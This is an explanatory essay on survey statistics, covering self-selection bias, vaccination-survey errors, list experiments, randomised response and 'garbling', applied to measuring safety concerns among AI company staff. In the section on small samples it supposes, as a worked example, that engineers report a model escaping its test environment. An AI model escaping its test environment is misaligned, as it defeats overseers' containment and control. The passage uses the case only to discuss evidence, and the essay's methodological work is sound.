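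The formula comes from a short piece of algebra. If answering were unrelated to being worried, the share of staff who both answer and are worried would be half of 4.17 per cent, or 2.085 per cent. In the example it is 2.585 per cent. The half-point excess is the covariance between answering and being worried, and dividing it by the 4.17 per cent who answered gives the 12-point error. Meng rewrites the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations to get his three terms. He assumes nothing about why people answered, so the formula holds for any survey, provided the answers are true.

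In this example, a correlation of 0.05 means that 5.2 per cent of worried employees answer, compared with 3.2 per cent of the others. Few people would notice such a difference, and a survey about whistleblowing could easily produce a bigger one. If worried staff were three times as likely to answer as their colleagues, 75 per cent of respondents would be worried.

Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate result. The number is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², so the 1,095 answers here are about as informative as 17 random ones. The usual margin of error for 1,095 answers, about three points, would give readers far too much confidence because it allows only for chance variation in a random sample.

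Getting more people to answer helps if the correlation stays the same. With half the staff answering and ρ still at 0.05, the error falls to 2.5 points, and the answers are as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng points out that, at the same correlation, answers from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would also be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the answers alone, because the data include only people who answered. A researcher needs either the true figure or experience from similar surveys. After the 2016 US presidential election, Meng compared a large survey with the actual votes and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump, meaning his supporters were slightly under-represented. Even a correlation that small would make answers from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, only about as informative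 as answers from 400 people chosen at random. In a company of 26,259 people, the same correlation would shift the result of the example survey by only about one point. But an election poll is not much like a survey about one's employer, and no one has checked a survey of AI staff against the true figures.

The bias could also run in the other direction. If worried employees fear that the company will trace their answers, they may be less likely to respond than contented ones, and the survey will understate how worried employees are.

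### A test with vaccination surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three 2021 surveys of American adults with the government's count of first vaccine doses. This was an unusually good test of the surveys because the count gave researchers the right answer.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
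| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets to members without home internet. The Facebook survey recruited people through their news feeds and under-represented those without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. In April 2021, its estimate from 250,000 weekly answers was less accurate than one from a random sample of ten people would have been.

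The errors also grew, from a few points in January to as many as 17 in May, so the surveys lacked the constant bias that would have let them track changes accurately. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objects that Meng's framework leaves out errors that don't come from sampling, and that the correlation can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. It also argues that a rise in the correlation need not mean that the sampling got worse. These objections are fair, but the two large surveys' estimates of how many people had been vaccinated were still wrong.

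### What small samples are good for

Self-selection makes it harder to estimate how common something is, but it can help show that it happened at all. Suppose that 16 of 16,000 employees saw a manager suppress a safety report. A researcher who interviewed 24 randomly chosen employees would have only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching a witness. A reporter who has written about safety tests may hear from one without looking, because the people who saw something alarming have the most reason to call.

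A document, such as Meta's leaked chatbot rules, makes a claim that something exists even stronger. Several accounts that agree can also be strong evidence if the sources reached their conclusions separately. Suppose three engineers each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong about whether a model escaped its test environment. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 per cent. If two of them heard about it from the third, the chance that all three are wrong is still one in five.

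The number of people a reporter approaches also matters. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of misreading some incident as an escape, a reporter who spoke to 300 would on average find three who were mistaken. The three accounts would be much more convincing if they agreed on details such as the date, the model and what it did, because people who are mistaken independently rarely make the same mistake.

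Small samples can also reveal change if the same people answer the same question twice. If 20 engineers rated their worry in June and again in September, and 15 gave a higher number in September, those 15 became more worried, or at least more willing to say so. If 20 different engineers answered in September, higher ratings might only mean that they were more anxious people to begin with. According to IBTimes UK, the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI laboratories began to shift in June 2026. He attributed the shift to more persistent models and the growing abilities that staff saw in internal tests. If he was describing the same people before and after June, his remark is better evidence of a change than of how many AI staff are worried, though it is still one man's impression.

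### Leavers, safety teams and friends of friends

Former employees are easier to reach than current ones and have less to fear, so they supply a large share of public criticism. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried, and that over a year 20 per cent of the worried employees leave and 10 per cent of the others do. The worried make up 60 of the 130 leavers, or 46 per cent. If half of those 60 and a tenth of the other 70 talk to reporters, the reporters hear from 37 people, 81 per cent of them worried. At the start of the year, only 30 per cent of all employees were worried. Among those who stayed, the share is 28 per cent, so a survey of current staff would slightly understate the original share.

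Safety researchers are also over-represented among those who speak. Readers can correct for this if they know which team each speaker belongs to. Suppose that safety staff are 10 per cent of a company and 70 per cent of them are worried, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Across the whole company, 25 per cent of staff are worried. In a sample where six out of ten people work on safety, the figure would be 50 per cent, but weighting each team by its share of the company brings it back to 25.

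That correction works only if the people who speak are typical of their own teams. An engineer who volunteers to talk about danger may be the one worried person on a product team of 30. The Census Bureau's vaccination survey had this problem. Its estimate was still 14 points too high after the bureau weighted responses by age, sex, education, race and state.

When reporters ask each source whom to call next, they tend to go from one worried person to another. Researchers who study groups without a membership list, such as trafficking victims, start in a similar way but can reduce this bias. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2023) describes a version in which each participant gives the researcher phone numbers for everyone they know in the group, and the researcher chooses at random whom to call. This prevents participants from sending the researcher only to like-minded friends. *Randomized Recruitment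 Driven Sampling* (2026) reports a trial of this approach with Bangladeshi garment workers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

AI engineers might well refuse to hand over their colleagues' phone numbers, particularly after a leak investigation. The method also can't reach people nobody in the chain knows. A reporter could still use part of it by asking each source for ten names from different teams and calling three at random.

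### Companies where nobody speaks

The share of staff who speak is the share who object multiplied by the share of objectors who are willing to say so. When no one speaks, at least one of those shares is close to zero, but an outsider can't tell which. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013), in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, use the term "silent corruption" for one such case, in which a wrongdoer threatens to punish anyone who seems to have informed on him, so nobody informs and the organisation appears clean.

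Silence of this kind can reverse a ranking of companies, because a company where more of the staff object may have fewer public critics. If 10 per cent of the staff at one company object to its safety practices and one in 20 of them speaks, the public hears from 0.5 per cent of the workforce. If 40 per cent object at a company that is stricter about staff speaking out, and one in 200 of them speaks, the public hears from 0.2 per cent.

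In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) calculate from a survey of Bangladeshi garment workers that 20 per cent said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1 per cent said they had experienced it. Several people can witness the same incident, but that probably doesn't explain a twentyfold gap. Asking employees of AI companies what they have seen happen to others may likewise bring out more than asking what has happened to them.

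### Questions that protect the person answering

The best starting point for measuring private opinion is to draw names at random from the full staff list and try hard to reach every person drawn. Researchers still can't control who answers, so if 70 per cent respond, the other 30 per cent could hold any opinion.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), Jeff Dominitz and Manski calculate a margin of error that includes these missing people. It is half the square root of r²/N + (1 − r)², where r is the response rate and N the number of answers. For 700 answers and a 70 per cent response rate, the margin is 15 points. For 1,095 answers and a 4.2 per cent response rate, it is 48 points, barely better than a guess. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the missing people differ as much as possible from those who answered. The real error is usually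 smaller, but the data can't show by how much.

Even people who respond may not tell the truth if they think their employer could find out what they said. Statisticians have several ways to hide an individual's answer while still learning about the group.

In a list experiment, half the participants see a list of four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think the company should stop training more powerful models for now." If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.3, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive one. Participants never say which statements apply to them, although anyone who answers "five" reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one.

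The protection makes the estimate much less precise. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, comparing two groups of 500 would give a margin of error of about 12 points. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about three points if they answered honestly.

Stanley Warner proposed another method, randomised response, in 1965. In one version, each person secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 or 2 says yes regardless of the truth, and everyone else answers honestly. An employee whose boss sees her "yes" can say that she rolled a 1. A third of people say yes because of the die, so if 60 per cent say yes altogether, the share whose honest answer is yes is (60 − 33.3) ÷ 66.7, or 40 per cent.

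This works only if people follow the die. Boudreau and colleagues cite research finding that participants often don't, and give the safer answer. Suppose 40 per cent of staff are worried, but those who aren't refuse to say yes when the die requires it. Then only 40 per cent say yes, and the formula gives an estimate of 10 per cent. The deniability also disappears, because everyone who says yes is worried. List experiments have a similar weakness, since a manager could press staff to report as few statements as they plausibly can.

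### Adding the noise by machine

Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the organisation add the noise. In their model, if a company investigates only when somebody complains, an investigation reveals to the accused manager that somebody did. If it sometimes investigates without a complaint, he can't be sure. The same idea works in a survey if the software records every "yes" as a yes and changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes". Participants don't have to roll dice or say anything untrue. Boudreau and colleagues call this method hard garbling.

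The researchers tested it at two factories of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They drew workers at random from the staff lists, tried to phone 3,578 of them outside working hours, and surveyed 2,245 (63 per cent). They could not reach most of the rest. They asked each worker whether a supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

About half answered these questions directly. For the others, the system recorded one in five answers as yes in advance, whatever the worker said. Interviewers explained this before asking, and told workers that anyone who said yes would therefore not be alone. The researchers then subtracted the noise:

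true share = (recorded share − 20%) ÷ 80%

| In the past year, a supervisor had | Asked directly | With garbling, noise removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatened them | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physically harassed them | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexually harassed them | 2.8% | 7.7% |

These figures combine several versions of the survey. Compared with the plainest version, garbling raised reports of threats by 45 per cent, of physical harassment by 290 per cent and of sexual harassment by 271 per cent. Chatting with workers first to build trust had no clear effect, and neither did leaving out questions about their team and supervisor. The last result is surprising, because most organisations leave out identifying questions to reassure people.

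The method protects workers because a recorded "yes" is only weak evidence that a particular worker reported harassment. If 5.7 per cent of workers report physical harassment, a manager who got hold of the records would see a yes for about 25 per cent. Each of those workers would have only a 23 per cent chance of having actually reported it.

The researchers also estimated that 40 per cent of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment. Where there was one such worker, the chance of a second was only 8 per cent. A rule that the company investigates only after two people complain would have missed most cases. If the same were true of safety concerns at an AI company, waiting for several reports about one manager would also be a mistake.

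The script also assured workers that the system made it safe to report a problem, which may have mattered more than the garbling. To check, Boudreau and colleagues asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the garbling group were no more likely to say yes, which suggests that they understood which answers had extra protection. About 9 per cent got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but the effect remained when the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as no. The researchers don't claim to have settled the matter, and suggest a trial that uses the same script but changes only one answer in 100.

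They also assumed that nobody falsely accused a supervisor. That assumption is reasonable where complaining brings shame and little gain, but it might not hold at an AI company during a bitter dispute.

### A survey of one AI company

Suppose an AI company with 5,000 employees wants to know whether staff think it should slow down the training of more powerful models, and how many have had a manager discourage them from raising a safety concern. A university team draws 1,000 names at random from the staff list and contacts those people on their personal phones, since the company may monitor its own accounts. Of the 1,000, 700 take part, and the company never learns who they were.

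The team asks the first question directly, and 420 of the 700 who take part (60 per cent) say that the company should slow down. If all 300 people who didn't take part disagree, the share among the 1,000 is 42 per cent, and if they all agree, it is 72 per cent. By Dominitz and Manski's method, the best single estimate is the midpoint, 57 per cent, give or take 15 points. The result rules out the idea that only a small group wants to slow down, but it doesn't quite prove that a majority does. The team could narrow the range most by going back to the 300. If 900 of the 1,000 took part, the range would be only ten points wide.

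It also asks participants to guess how their colleagues answered, to check for pluralistic ignorance.

The team uses garbling for the second question because answering yes means accusing a manager. Before the interviews begin, it sets 140 of the 700 records to yes. At the end, 196 records, or 28 per cent, show a yes. Correcting for the preset records gives (28 − 20) ÷ 80, so about 10 per cent of participants, or 70 people, had a manager discourage them. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with 2.2 for a direct question. It would have been over four if the software had decided at random, record by record, whether to change each answer, because the number of changed answers would have been uncertain too. Boudreau and colleagues fixed the number in advance for the same reason, although they note that this protects people slightly less if the data leak.

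The 300 people who did not respond again create more uncertainty than the noise. Depending on their experiences, the share among all 1,000 could be from 7 to 37 per cent. The team could compare response rates across departments to see whether people in some were avoiding the survey. In the factories, teams with more reported harassment were not clearly less likely to respond.

Garbling would work badly for the first question. When 60 per cent of people say yes anyway, a recorded "yes" would be genuine 88 per cent of the time, so garbling would do little to protect the people who gave that answer. A recorded "no" would always be genuine, which would expose anyone on a worried team who thinks the company should carry on at full speed. If both answers are risky, the software has to reverse some of each. Reversing a random 30 per cent of answers would make a recorded "yes" genuine 78 per cent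 of the time and a recorded "no" 61 per cent of the time. The margin of error would rise from about four points to nine.

Engineers would understand this more easily than most people, but they would also be quicker to ask how they can know that the software does what the team says. The team could publish its code and, before the first interview, give someone both sides trust a sealed list of the records it had set to yes. The results also depend on every interviewer following the procedure for entering garbled answers. In the factories, one interviewer ignored it, and the researchers had to throw out 101 interviews.

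Only 70 of the 196 recorded "yes" answers are genuine, so management could not fairly discipline anyone based on one. It could respond to the overall figure by training managers, or by having someone from outside a department sit in on that department's release decisions. In a 2014 version of their paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise organisations to get people complaining first, and then to act on complaints more forcefully without making any single complaint easier to trace. An AI company following this advice would run the survey once or twice with mild consequences, and strengthen its response only after staff had seen that nobody suffered for answering.
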